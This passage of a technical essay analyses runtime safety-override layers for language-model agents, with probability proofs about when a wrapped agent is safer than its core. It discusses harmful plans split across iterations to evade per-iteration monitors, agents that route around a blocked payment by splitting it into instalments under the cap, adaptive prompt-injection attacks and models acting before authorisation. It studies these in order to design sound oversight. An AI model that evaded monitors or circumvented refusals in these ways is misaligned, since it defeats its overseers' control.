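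A short horizon also brings back the problem with waiting. With a horizon of three calls and a risk limit of 3%, this rule would keep the synchronisation tool running, since three waits carry a total risk of 2.97% and the shutdown carries a risk of 5%.

### Agents that run for many iterations

Language-model agents increasingly work in long loops, finding new tasks and carrying them out without supervision. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, study safeguards that check each iteration and then reset. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the next iteration has at least a probability ε of a failure that the safeguard misses. The probability of at least one failure in N iterations is then at least

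1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

The iterations don't need to be independent, because ε is a lower bound after every possible history. A safeguard that works in 95% of iterations has a more than 50% chance of failing at least once in 14 iterations.

Real failure rates may not follow this curve. In one test by Wu and colleagues, a safeguard of this type failed in 2.9% of runs with 5 iterations, 6.2% with 10 and 6.2% with 20. If the failure rate per iteration were constant, 2.9% at 5 iterations would imply about 11% at 20. Wu and colleagues accept that the plateau doesn't support a constant rate.

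Whether a wrapped agent is safer than its core depends as much on the number of steps as on the risk of each. Suppose the core alone finishes a task in 10 calls with a 0.5% risk at each, for a total risk of 4.9%. A layer reduces the risk per call to 0.4%, but its refusals send the core on detours, and the task now takes 30 calls. The total risk rises to 11.3%. If a layer cuts the risk per call by a fifth, the whole run becomes less safe once the number of calls grows by more than about a quarter.

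Better checks within each iteration can't always solve the problem. Wu and colleagues consider a harmful plan spread over several iterations, where the monitor's observations have the same joint probabilities as in legitimate work. Any monitor that judges the iterations separately, however capable, then raises the alarm equally often in both cases. To catch 95% of the harmful runs, it would have to stop 95% of the legitimate ones. Matching joint probabilities are a strict condition, and resetting the monitor between iterations does not guarantee them. To do better, the layer needs evidence from outside these observations, such as a record of where each task came from and who authorised it.

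Their own layer keeps such records and a running count of suspicious actions for the whole loop. They prove a limit on the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions that doesn't grow with the number of iterations. Let B be the number of suspicious actions at which the layer halts the loop, m the largest number of irreversible actions in one iteration, and d the minimum probability that a final check catches an unauthorised action that the rules had let through. The limit is

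B + m − 1 + m/d

With B = 3, m = 2 and d = 0.5, the expected number is at most 8, however long the loop runs. The proof relies on the loop halting when it reaches the budget or when the final check makes a detection.

The layer also keeps a risk score and blocks dangerous tasks while the score is high. If the score fades at a constant rate, these tasks become available again after a fixed number of quiet iterations, even in a very long run. Wu and colleagues therefore stop the score from fading once the agent has broken certain rules. Their layer has no procedure for clearing the score afterwards, and in a test of how this affects task completion, no run completed all its tasks.

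## When the core resumes after an override

Suppose a firm allows its office agent to spend at most €100 a day, and its override layer blocks any single payment above €55. The core has already spent €30 when it proposes to pay €60 for a software licence. Running alone, it makes the payment, reaches a total of €90 and stops for the day. With the layer, the payment is blocked and the core continues with the refusal in its history. It then has a 90% chance of moving on without the licence and a 10% chance of buying it from another supplier, who charges two instalments of €50. In that case, the layer allows both instalments because each is below €55, and the total reaches €130, so the layer has induced a violation of the daily limit.

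Sharing the random draws doesn't prevent this. The coupling proof for a terminal fallback works because both runs apply the same function to the same history and the same draw. After an override the histories differ, so the same draw can produce different events. Say the draw for the next call is U = 0.95. In the unwrapped run, the core has its licence and stops, whatever U is. In the wrapped run, the core goes to the other supplier because U is above 0.9. The environment's draws can also have different effects in the two runs, because a W that would make the bank time out has no effect in a run that isn't paying anyone at that call.

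A proof for a core that resumes therefore needs some information about how the core behaves after an override. This can be either the probability of harm during the rest of the run or a ranking of states by danger whose order the core always preserves.

### The risk-to-go test

Let R(h, a) be the probability that a run contains a violation if the agent takes action a after history h and the core then continues without the layer. This is the *risk-to-go* of the action. The layer passes the test if it overrides a proposal only when

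R(h, fallback) ≤ R(h, proposal)

The left-hand side has to include any refusal message that the core will see, since the core may react to it. For the licence, the risk-to-go is 0% if the payment goes out and 10% if the layer blocks it, so the layer should let the €60 through. The payment is over the layer's €55 limit, but it doesn't break the firm's rule, which is about the daily total. The test also rules out overriding the archiving script, where the fallback was safer at the next step (1% against 5%) but had a risk-to-go of 20.8%.

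Both sides of the comparison assume that the core runs unwrapped from the next call onward, although the layer actually stays in place. The proof shows why this assumption is sufficient.

### Adding the layer one call at a time

For a run of 50 calls, we can define 51 agents, H₀ to H₅₀. Agent Hₖ has the layer for its first k calls and runs as the bare core afterwards, so H₀ is the core alone and H₅₀ is the wrapped agent.

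Compare H₁₉ with H₂₀, using the same random draws for both. Both have the layer for the first 19 calls, so they reach call 20 with the same history and the core proposes the same action. If the trigger doesn't fire, both agents execute the proposal and continue unwrapped, and the two runs are identical to the end. If it fires, H₁₉ executes the proposal, H₂₀ executes the fallback, and the unwrapped core takes over in both. From that point their risks are R(h, proposal) and R(h, fallback), which are exactly the two numbers in the test. H₂₀ is therefore at most as likely to commit a violation as H₁₉. The same argument applies to every pair of neighbours:

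P(violation, H₅₀) ≤ P(violation, H₄₉) ≤ … ≤ P(violation, H₀)

This gives whole-run dominance, but not pathwise dominance. If the proposal has a risk-to-go of 5% and the fallback has 4%, the layer may override. The fallback can still lead to a violation on draws where the proposal would not have, and each such draw is an induced violation.

The proof also covers two layers in a row if the second compares its fallback with the action the first one outputs. Each replacement then has no more risk-to-go than the action it replaces, so the final action has no more than the core's original proposal.

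Reinforcement learning has a similar standard result, the *policy improvement theorem*. *Policy Improvement Theorem (Sutton & Barto)* (2021), a set of notes on Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), states it for two deterministic policies. Suppose that, in every state, taking the new policy's action once and then returning to the old policy earns at least as much on average as following the old policy throughout. Then following the new policy throughout also earns at least as much on average as following the old one. Here, the old policy is the core, the new policy is the wrapped agent, and a run earns 1 if it contains no violation and 0 otherwise. The proof with hybrid agents needs a slightly weaker condition than the theorem, because the comparison only has to hold after histories that the wrapped agent can reach.

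*Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (2023) uses the same technique for a harder comparison, where both the policy and the environment change. Its hybrids follow one policy in one environment for the first j steps, then switch to the other policy in the other environment. A layer that also changes how the bank or the file system responds would need an argument like this.

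### What each override adds

The chain of hybrids also gives the exact size of the change. Moving from one hybrid to the next changes the risk only when the trigger fires at that call, and then by the difference between the two risks-to-go. Adding up all fifty moves gives

P(violation, wrapped) − P(violation, core) = E[ Σ ( R(h, fallback) − R(h, proposal) ) ]

where the sum runs over all overrides in a run of the wrapped agent and E is the average over such runs. An override that comes after a violation adds nothing, because both terms are then 1.

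The synchronisation tool, with its 1% risk per wait and 5% risk for the shutdown, is a good check of this formula. Suppose the layer makes the agent wait at all fifty calls. At each of the first 49 calls, waiting once and then letting the core shut the tool down has a risk-to-go of 5.95%, so the override adds 0.95 percentage points if no violation has happened yet. At call 50 the run is about to end, so waiting carries only a 1% risk and the override lowers the risk by 4 points. After weighting each override by the chance that the run is still free of violations, the first 49 add 36.9 points and the last subtracts 2.4. The total, 34.5 points, equals the difference between the wrapped agent's 39.5% and the core's 5%.

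The formula is a version of the *performance difference lemma*. According to *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023), one of the first statements of the lemma is in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* by Kakade and Langford (2002), for runs with no fixed end where later rewards count for less. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the lemma in a few lines by following a single run of the new policy and tracking the old policy's expected reward.

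Along a run of the wrapped agent, the core's risk-to-go starts at the core's overall risk and ends at 1 if the run contains a violation, or at 0 if it doesn't. As long as the core's own actions go through, the risk-to-go varies by chance but stays the same on average. Only overrides shift the average, so these shifts add up to the difference between the two agents' risks.

The average is over histories that the wrapped agent reaches, so developers have to run the wrapped agent to count the overrides after the first. A recording of the core alone is enough to find the first override, but the later ones come after histories that the core might never have produced.

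### When the comparison is slightly wrong

Nobody knows the exact risk-to-go of a language-model agent. Suppose the layer sometimes overrides when it shouldn't, but the fallback's risk-to-go never exceeds the proposal's by more than ε. Each override then adds at most ε to the sum, so

P(violation, wrapped) ≤ P(violation, core) + ε × (expected number of overrides)

With ε = 0.002 and an average of 3 overrides per run, the excess risk is at most 0.006. If the core's risk is 2%, the wrapped agent's risk is at most 2.6%. Calls where the layer doesn't intervene add nothing, however many there are. The bound also holds if ε is only the average error per override, so a few bad comparisons don't invalidate it.

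But a core that responds to each refusal with another forbidden proposal might be overridden 40 times in a run, and the bound then allows 8 extra percentage points of risk. The firm could end the run at the fourth trigger instead of letting the core resume. If halting is safe, at most three overrides in any run can add risk, so the excess is at most 0.6 points.

The obvious way to compare the risks of the two options is to copy the agent and its environment at the moment of the proposal, run the core many times from each option and count the violations. If both risks are near 5%, estimating their difference to within ε = 0.002 with 95% confidence takes about 90,000 runs per option. That is too many to run before every payment, and no one can copy the real bank or the real suppliers. A developer could instead train a model to predict the risk-to-go, and override only if the predicted risk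 of the fallback is lower by a margin of at least the model's error. The margin restores the exact inequality, but the layer then lets through dangerous actions that are only slightly worse than the fallback.

A trigger needs no estimate if it fires only when the proposed action is certain to break a rule, because the action's risk-to-go is then 100% and no fallback can be worse. One example is a trigger that adds each payment to the day's total and fires when the sum exceeds €100. It would let the €60 licence payment through but would have blocked the second €50 instalment, which took the total from €80 to €130. A layer with this kind of trigger satisfies the inequality with any fallback and any reaction from the core. It even gives pathwise dominance, because in any run with an override, the core alone would have committed a violation at that call.

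A small amount of uncertainty does little damage here. If 2% of payments fail because the bank times out, an induced violation can occur only when the core's forbidden payment is one of the failures. With shared draws, this happens in at most 2% of the runs that contain an override. The hard cases are triggers that fire before the core has proposed anything that breaks a rule, which developers want for harm that builds up over several steps.

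### Keeping the runs in order

The ranking approach replaces these probabilities with a statement about which of two states is more dangerous. For the spending limit, the natural ranking is by amount spent so far. The aim is to show that when the two runs share draws, the wrapped run never spends more in total than the unwrapped one.

The mathematics goes back to *Stochastic Inequalities on Partially Ordered Spaces* (Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien, 1977), which compares two probability distributions over ranked outcomes. One distribution is lower than the other if no bounded function that rises with the ranking has a higher average under it. Using a result of Strassen's, the paper shows that this holds exactly when the two distributions have a coupling in which the first outcome never ranks above the second. For example, if one agent is at most as likely as another to spend more than x in total,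 for every x, we can pair their runs so that the first agent never spends more than the second.

The theorem also applies to processes that unfold over time. *A Unified Stability Theory for Classical and Monotone Markov Chains* (2024) covers two copies of the same process. If the process preserves the ranking from one step to the next and one copy starts at or below the other, the two can be coupled so that it always stays at or below the other. *Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams* (2019) reviews the theorem for two processes with different transition rules, one of which dominates the other, as is the case with the wrapped agent and the core.

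The proof for an override layer proceeds one call at a time. The assumption at the start of each call is that the wrapped run is no more dangerous than the unwrapped run.

1. If the trigger doesn't fire, the core acts in both runs. The ranking survives if the core and the environment preserve it, meaning that the same U and W never move the less dangerous run past the more dangerous one.
2. If the trigger fires, the fallback must leave the wrapped run in a state at most as dangerous as its own proposal would have. By the first step, that proposal would have left it at most as dangerous as the unwrapped run.

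The two runs start in the same state, so they stay in order to the end. Violations must also be defined so that whenever the less dangerous run contains one, the more dangerous run does too. *A Course in Interacting Particle Systems* (2017) calls such events increasing, and a total above €100 is an example. The layer therefore never induces a violation under this coupling, which is pathwise dominance. Preserving the ranking also implies the risk-to-go test, since the core then has no more risk-to-go from the less dangerous state than from the more dangerous one, so a developer who can establish the ranking doesn't need to estimate any risks.

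In the licence example, the fallback blocks the payment, which leaves the wrapped run at €30 while the unwrapped run goes to €90. What happens next depends on the core.

If the core moves on, both runs make the same payments afterward, and the wrapped total stays €60 lower. The override is harmless and might help. If a €20 bill came in later, the core alone would reach €110 and break the limit, while the wrapped agent would reach €50.

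If the core goes to the other supplier, the first instalment brings the wrapped run's spending to €80, still below the unwrapped run's €90. The second brings it to €130, so the ranking no longer holds. A core can spend more after a refusal and still preserve the ranking, as long as the wrapped run's total doesn't exceed the unwrapped run's. Here the wrapped run had spent €60 less than the unwrapped one, but the core then spent another €100.

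The archiving script's fallback fails the same test if states with more files left to delete are ranked as more dangerous. The fallback leaves 22 files to delete, while the script usually leaves none, so the failure occurs at the override, before the core has done anything.

The condition is hard for a language model to satisfy because the model reacts to everything in its context. A ranking by total spending treats two histories with €30 spent as equally dangerous, even if only one contains a refusal. The core must then spend the same amount after both, in effect ignoring the refusal. The ranking can instead treat histories with a refusal as more dangerous, but the proof must then show that a refusal never leads the core to spend more than the blocked amount. With several rules, the ranking also becomes partial. If one run has spent less than another but has more unprotected files, neither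 ranks as safer, and the proof no longer applies once an override leads to such a pair. The condition suits a program that works down a list of invoices and skips any that the layer refuses, but it is much less plausible for an agent that looks for another way to reach its goal after a refusal.

### Comparing with the fallback's risk

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng avoid having to predict the core. Their layer also compares two futures, but the fallback takes over in both:

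(risk of the proposal now, fallback afterwards) − (risk of the fallback now and afterwards)

If this difference exceeds a tolerance η, the layer overrides the core. Developers usually choose the fallback and can study it in advance, so these two risks are easier to estimate than the core's.

With exact estimates and η = 0, the performance difference lemma implies that the wrapped agent's risk is at most the risk of running the fallback from the start, whatever the core is. The fallback doesn't have to be safe everywhere. In a state where it is bound to fail, no proposal can be riskier than the fallback, so the layer stops intervening and lets the core act. A layer with a fixed limit on risk would keep handing control to the fallback there, even though the fallback couldn't help.

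The result doesn't imply the relative guarantee, because the core may be safer than the fallback. Suppose the office agent has to free up disk space, and the core proposes to begin a transfer to another drive. The risk is 1% if the core finishes the transfer and 8% if the fallback has to finish it. The fallback would instead run an old clean-up script that does the whole job in one call, with a risk of 5%. The layer compares 8% with 5% and runs the script. The wrapped agent's risk is then 5%, which is no higher than the fallback's but higher than the core's 1%. The risk-to-go test compares 5% with 1% and allows the transfer.

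For estimates with errors, Wagener and colleagues prove a more general bound. Their risk is an average over runs of different lengths, with weights that shrink by a factor γ at each step. For small errors, the bound is

P(violation, wrapped) ≤ estimated risk of the fallback + (σ + η) / (1 − γ)

Here σ is the largest amount by which the risk estimate for any action can fall below the figure you get by looking one step ahead and applying the same estimate there. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, the last term is 100(σ + η). If an otherwise perfect estimate is off by up to 0.001, σ can be as large as 0.00199, which raises the bound by almost 20 percentage points. In the risk-to-go test, the same error in both estimates makes the comparison wrong by at most 0.002, or 0.6 percentage points over three overrides.

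The gap comes from the choice of benchmark. When the benchmark is the fallback, every action the layer lets through can add up to η to the risk, and the layer lets most actions through. Only overrides can add risk when the benchmark is the core, but getting this smaller penalty requires estimates of what the core will do.

The two tests also differ in which errors they tolerate. Overestimating the fallback's risk loosens the bound of Wagener and colleagues but keeps it valid. In the risk-to-go test, overestimating the fallback's risk is also safe, but if the layer overestimates the proposal's risk, it may replace the safer action.

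In practice their layer did much better than the bound suggests. In one task, a simulated robot earned rewards for following a circle at speed but had to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. The fallback braked until the robot stood still. One version of the layer used a neural network to estimate risk, with η = 0.08, which makes the bound at least 8, too high to limit a probability. An intermediate step in their proof gives a tighter bound, but even with a perfectly safe fallback it allows a risk of about 89%. Every version of the layer still had far fewer violations during training than the standard methods they compared it with. Those methods train their own policies, so the experiment didn't compare the same core with and without the layer and doesn't test the relative claim.

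In another of their experiments, the layer underestimated the risk because its model gave the robot half its real mass, which made braking look more effective than it was. Violations accumulated during training. There were far fewer when they also counted being close to the edge as a partial violation, which deliberately overestimates the risk.

### Taking the layer away

Removing a layer raises the risk by at most the probability of an override, by the earlier bound on how much a layer can reduce the risk. Wagener and colleagues prove this without a coupling. They split the core's violating runs into those that contain an action the layer would have overridden and those that don't. The second group is at least as likely under the wrapped agent as under the core, because the layer lets all of those actions through and the fallback may choose some of them as well.

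The bound is most useful for a core that learned to avoid overrides while training behind the layer. If the core's average score in that training is within ε of the best possible, removing the layer adds at most ε divided by the size of the override penalty. With ε = 0.01, that is 1 percentage point for a penalty of 1 and 10 points for a penalty of 0.1, the value used in the paper's experiments with a simulated running robot.

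This guarantee requires that the core can always find an action the layer would accept. When trained with a simple layer that looked only one step ahead, the running robot committed no violations during training but was consistently unsafe once the layer was removed. Wagener and colleagues think this is probably because the layer would have overridden every available action in some states, so the core couldn't learn to avoid overrides there. Cores trained with layers that planned 16 steps ahead stayed safe after the layer was removed.

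## The assumption of identical randomness

The coupling proofs give the core and the wrapped agent the same random draws. No real firm could arrange this, but whole-run dominance doesn't require it, because the shared draws are only a device for comparing two probabilities. The proofs do require the draws to have the same probabilities with and without the layer, and a layer can break this condition before it overrides anything. A claim that the layer never makes a particular run worse also depends on how the same chance events would have played out without the layer.

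### Shared draws as a proof device

Suppose the core's risk is 10% and the wrapped agent's is 4%. Draw one number U uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the core commit a violation if U is below 0.10 and the wrapped agent if U is below 0.04. Both agents then have the right risk, and whenever the wrapped agent commits a violation, so does the core. Such a coupling exists for any two risks as long as the wrapped agent's is no higher. Conversely, if some coupling makes the wrapped agent's violations a subset of the core's, its risk cannot be higher. The wrapped agent's risk is therefore no higher than the core's exactly when such a coupling exists. The hard part is finding one that a developer can verify without already knowing both risks.

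This is the simplest case of the theorem on ranked outcomes that Kamae and colleagues used. That theorem is named after Strassen, for *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (1965), although Lindvall notes in *On Strassen's Theorem on Stochastic Domination* (1999) that Strassen mentions it only briefly, as one application of a more general theorem. For outcomes on a single scale, such as total spending, one shared random number is still enough. In this *quantile coupling*, which *A monotone isomorphism theorem* (2015) describes, each agent gets the outcome at the same percentile of its own distribution.

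*Coupling Theory, Optimal Transport, and Strassen's Theorem for Eventual Domination* (2025) states the theorem's condition in terms of *monotone sets*. A monotone set that contains an outcome also contains every outcome that ranks higher. The wrapped agent must be no more likely than the core to end up in any of these sets.

If the only outcomes are "violation" and "no violation", there is just one inequality to check, but the office agent has two rules, so there are more. Suppose the core breaks both rules together in 10% of runs and neither in the rest, while the wrapped agent breaks only the payment cap in 6% of runs and only the file rule in another 6%. A firm that checked each rule separately would see its violation rate fall from 10% to 6%, but would miss that the probability of breaking at least one rule rises from 10% to 12%.

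### What the layer must leave unchanged

Until the first override, the tasks, inputs, timing and chance events must have the same probabilities with the layer as without it. Medical trials rely on a similar assumption. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) require the distribution of patients' characteristics and potential outcomes to be the same in the study and in the later treatment decision. Installing the layer can itself change the distribution of tasks, inputs, timing and chance events.

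It helps to imagine the layer in *shadow mode*, where it inspects every call as usual but never replaces one. The change in risk then has two parts:

P(violation, wrapped) − P(violation, core) = [P(violation, wrapped) − P(violation, shadow)] + [P(violation, shadow) − P(violation, core)]

The coupling proofs show that the first bracket is at most zero. The second bracket measures the effect of the layer's presence, which the proofs assume is zero.

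Delay alone can make the wrapped agent less safe than its core. Suppose the core confirms that a file has a backup and deletes the file one second later. In any given second, there is a 0.01% chance that a colleague's clean-up job removes the backup. Over 40 deletions, the risk of losing a file this way is about 0.4%. If the layer's inspection adds four seconds to each deletion, the risk rises to about 2%, even if the layer's trigger never fires. The layer could avoid most of the added risk by repeating the backup check just before it releases each deletion.

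A prompt that mentions the layer can have a larger effect. Suppose the core normally checks for backups itself and has a risk of 2%. If it is told in its prompt that a safety layer inspects every action, it stops checking, and its risk in shadow mode rises to 8%. The layer then catches 70% of the bad runs, leaving a risk of 2.4%. The layer's log records that it prevented most violations, but the firm was slightly safer without it. The layer would have to catch 75% to break even. The prompt might also make the core more careful, in which case the second bracket would be negative.

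Some forms of resampling also change what the core does before any override. Suppose the core would pay an invoice with probability 0.7 and open the contract folder with probability 0.3. If the layer requests three proposals at every call and passes on the most common one, the probability of a payment rises to 0.784. A layer that only uses up one of the core's random numbers does no harm. It shifts the core's later draws by one place, which would prevent an exact replay of the run, but the new draws have the same probabilities as the old ones.

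People may also react to the layer by giving the agent riskier work. Suppose the layer halves the risk of every task, from 1% to 0.5% for routine tasks and from 10% to 5% for difficult ones. Before the installation, one task in ten was difficult, so the average risk was 1.9%. The firm now trusts the agent more, so half of its tasks are difficult, and the average risk rises to 2.75%. The inequality still holds, because the core alone would have a risk of 5.5% on the new mix. But it compares two agents on the same tasks, so it doesn't imply that violations will fall after the installation.

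Attackers can adapt in a similar way. Suppose an outsider plants instructions in emails, using a standard attack that succeeds in 3% of runs against the core but never against the wrapped agent. Once the firm installs the wrapper and the attack stops working, the outsider develops another that the trigger cannot detect and that succeeds in 6% of runs against either agent. The firm's risk is now double what it was before the wrapper, even though the new attack would have worked equally well against the core alone.

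If no attack succeeds more often against the wrapped agent than against the core, then the best attack against the wrapped agent succeeds at most as often as the best attack against the core. This argument fails if the layer has weaknesses of its own, such as a bug in the code that reads payment details, because these give an attacker options that the core alone doesn't.

### Whether the layer made a particular run worse

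Suppose the wrapped agent has just deleted a file that had no backup, and the firm asks whether the core alone would have avoided this. With a core risk of 10% and a wrapped risk of 4%, let i be the share of induced violations. The other shares follow:

| | Wrapped: violation | Wrapped: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core: violation | 4% − i | 6% + i | 10% |
| Core: no violation | i | 90% − i | 90% |
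| Total | 4% | 96% | 100% |

None of these shares can be negative, so i can be anything from 0 to 4%, and the share of prevented violations is between 6% and 10%. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) derives these bounds for any yes-or-no outcome and shows that they are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further information or assumptions. Testing more runs of each agent would only give more precise values for the 10% and the 4%. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves that a single formula gives sharp bounds for outcomes with any number of values, which a firm would need to distinguish minor violations from serious ones.

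The range exists because different models of chance can produce the same rates. Suppose again that the core commits a violation when U is below 0.10. If the wrapped agent does so when U is below 0.04, the induced rate is zero. If it does so when U is above 0.96, the induced rate is 4%. If its violations depend on a separate random number, the induced rate is 3.6%. Tian and Pearl show that the rates determine the answer under *monotonicity*, the assumption that the change never has the opposite effect in any individual case. Here, that would mean assuming the claim in question, that the layer never makes a run worse.

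### What narrows the range

*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of the causal structure can tighten the bounds. For a layer that changes nothing before it intervenes, prevented and induced violations together cannot exceed the override rate, since the two runs differ only after an override:

(6% + i) + i ≤ P(override)

If the trigger fires in 8% of runs, the induced rate is at most 1%. If it fires in 14% or more, the override rate adds no information.

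The coupling proof for a terminal fallback that is always safe shows that the induced rate is zero, whatever the chance events after the override would have been.

Records of how people use a layer can also narrow the range. Suppose a vendor runs a randomised trial and finds violations in 10% of runs without the layer and 4% with it, then lets customers choose whether to turn it on. Half do, and they have violations in 7% of runs. The other half have violations in 17%. Since the average risk without the layer is 10% across both halves, the customers who turned it on would have had a risk of only 3% without it. The layer therefore raised their risk by 4 percentage points. Because they make up half the total, at least 2% of all runs would contain an induced violation if everyone used the layer, and the range narrows from 0–4% to 2–4%.

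By the same calculation, the layer would lower the other half's risk from 17% to 1%. If both halves reversed their choices, the overall risk would be 2%, compared with 4% if everyone used the layer. This assumes that later customers resemble those in the trial and that being free to choose doesn't change how they use the agent.

The figures could matter in a dispute over liability. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned legal responsibility when an exposure more than doubles a risk. Among the customers who turned the layer on, the risk more than doubled, from 3% to 7%, so the layer must have caused at least four in seven of their violations.

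### Choosing a model of chance

Knowing all of the environment's probabilities isn't enough to determine what would have happened in a particular run under a different action. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show this with an action that leads to one of four states, with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%. Under a different action, the probabilities are 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. A program can simulate either action by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces whose lengths match that action's probabilities, drawing a number U uniformly from the interval, and choosing the state whose piece contains U.

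Suppose the first action led to state 2, so U was between 0.25 and 0.5. If the pieces follow the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same U would have led to state 3 under the other action. If the last two pieces swap places, it would have led to state 4. Both orders give every state the right probability under both actions.

State 3 is an odd answer, because the other action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called *counterfactual stability*. An outcome can replace the observed one only if the change of action multiplies its probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the observed outcome's. Their *Gumbel-max model*, which meets this condition, draws a random number for each possible outcome from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the outcome's probability and selects the outcome with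 the highest total. To work out what would have happened under another action, one keeps the random numbers and changes the probabilities.

Oberst and Sontag prove that for a yes-or-no outcome, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity. If we apply the Gumbel-max model to the office agent's overall risks of 10% and 4%, the induced rate is therefore zero. This result comes entirely from the assumption, since we cannot use data to distinguish the model from others with the same probabilities.

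A Gumbel-max model of the overall result can also be wrong. Suppose one run in ten reaches the proposal to buy the €60 software licence, and at that point the core alone never breaks the spending limit but the wrapped agent breaks it 10% of the time. Then at least 1% of all runs contain an induced violation under any model of chance. The Gumbel-max model would still give an induced rate of zero, while a model that followed each run call by call would count these violations.

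Oberst and Sontag use their model to find cases that experts should examine. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they trained a new policy on 1,000 patient records that left out glucose levels and diabetes. Both standard methods and the Gumbel-max model wrongly rated it above the policy that had produced the records. But the model also identified patients who had died and would supposedly have lived under the new policy. One of these cases showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A developer could likewise examine the violations that a layer supposedly prevented, without relying on the model's estimate of their number.

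In a simulation, the developer can record the random numbers and rerun the same case with a different action, but the result still depends on how the program turns those numbers into outcomes. A simulator that divides an interval into pieces and one that uses Gumbel noise can give every outcome the same probability but produce different induced violations.

### Giving induced violations extra weight

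A firm might object more to a violation that its layer caused than to one that the layer failed to prevent. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, defend this kind of preference with an example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but half of the patients the second treatment kills, or 10% of all patients, would have survived without treatment.

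They define harm as the expected loss compared with what would have happened under a default action, counting only the cases where the default would have been better. If the default is to run the core alone and all violations are equally bad, the layer's harm is its induced rate and its benefit is its prevented rate. A firm that counts each induced violation as 1 + λ violations would accept the layer if

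6% + i ≥ (1 + λ) × i

This simplifies to λ × i ≤ 6%. In the worst case i is 4%, so the layer passes as long as λ is at most 1.5. The firm can therefore approve the layer without knowing the induced rate, unless it weighs an induced violation more than 2.5 times as heavily as a prevented one. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on harm in this way when nobody knows the causal model.

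Other statisticians reject the extra weight. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call similar proposals by Judea Pearl and others "dangerously misguided", because any rule that doesn't maximise recoveries leads to fewer of them. For example, suppose one layer leaves a risk of 4% and has an induced rate of 4%, while another leaves a risk of 5% and induces no violations. With λ = 1, the first scores 10 − 2 × 4 = 2 and the second scores 5. The firm would therefore choose the second layer, although it allows one more violation in every hundred runs. The firm could never check its reasoning by observing the agents, since each real run happens either with the layer or without it.

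Sarvet and Stensrud avoid this problem with an *interventionist* definition of harm, under which a treatment does harm if it raises the average risk for patients with known characteristics. By this definition, the layer harms the customers who chose to turn it on, and the vendor can act on that by advising them to turn it off. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) answers an example from Mueller and Pearl in which only counterfactual reasoning seemed to detect a harmful treatment. It argues that the interventionist approach also detects the harm when it uses the same non-experimental data, and that under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions the two approaches always agree on whether a treatment is harmful.

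The objection to giving extra weight to violations the layer causes is strongest when all violations are equally harmful and nobody can tell in advance which runs the layer will make worse. The firm can then avoid those violations only by allowing a larger number that the layer would have prevented.

Researchers also disagree about which violations a layer causes. In the earlier case, a fallback breaks a rule at step 3 in a run where the core would have broken one at step 9. Under Richens and colleagues' basic definition, the fallback does no harm because the outcome is the same either way. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a broader definition of causation, under which an action can be harmful even if the result would have been just as bad without it. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for all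 but simple models.

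## The assumption of a fixed core

The coupling proofs use a single function, π, for the core's proposals in both runs. Given the same history and the same draw, the core must therefore propose the same action whether or not the layer is there. A core that reacts to an override during a run still meets this condition, but one that has trained behind the layer may not. The same is true of a core that its developers have updated or given more authority since they installed the layer.

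### Reactions to an override

A language model with fixed weights is still the same function when it reads a refusal and changes its plan. Its input is new, and the core alone would respond to that input in the same way. The proof by hybrid agents already allows for this, since the risk-to-go of a fallback includes whatever the core does after the refusal. But the core's behavior can change greatly after an override, even though the function is fixed.

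Wrapping an agent sometimes changes its core's behavior for the better. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, asked small language models to change a file in a production system, which they were allowed to do only after getting confirmation. A model with 3 billion parameters tried to change the file's permissions before it had confirmation. When the layer blocked the attempt and asked the model again, the model went back to get confirmation. It completed the task in 38.7% of runs with the layer and 3.3% without it, and the share of runs that ended in harm fell from 78.7% to zero. A terminal fallback would have ended each blocked run at the first refusal.

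An agent may also keep notes from one run to the next. If Monday's refusal is in the notes on Tuesday, the wrapped agent starts Tuesday with a different history than the unwrapped core would have, and the coupling proof fails at its first step. The firm can avoid this by treating the whole week as one run. But then a fallback that ends Monday's work is no longer terminal, because the core acts again on Tuesday with the refusal in its notes. The firm would need to apply the risk-to-go test to the whole week.

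In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how such notes affect later proposals. They had three language models write a general principle based on the refusals they had received, then gave them new tasks with forbidden actions whose names they had never seen. The rate of forbidden proposals fell from 34% to 0% for one model, from 43% to 26% for another and from 55% to 43% for the third. Each model had only seven new tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant when tasks were the unit of analysis. The notes worked at least as well when the researchers scrambled which reason belonged to which refusal. The notes therefore seem to have made the models less likely to propose the general kinds of action they had been refused, without teaching them a specific rule.

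### Training behind the layer

A reinforcement-learning agent learns that an action is dangerous by taking it and losing reward. If a layer always blocks the action, the agent never loses that reward and may keep treating the action as a reasonable choice. The layer then has to keep blocking it for as long as the agent is in use.

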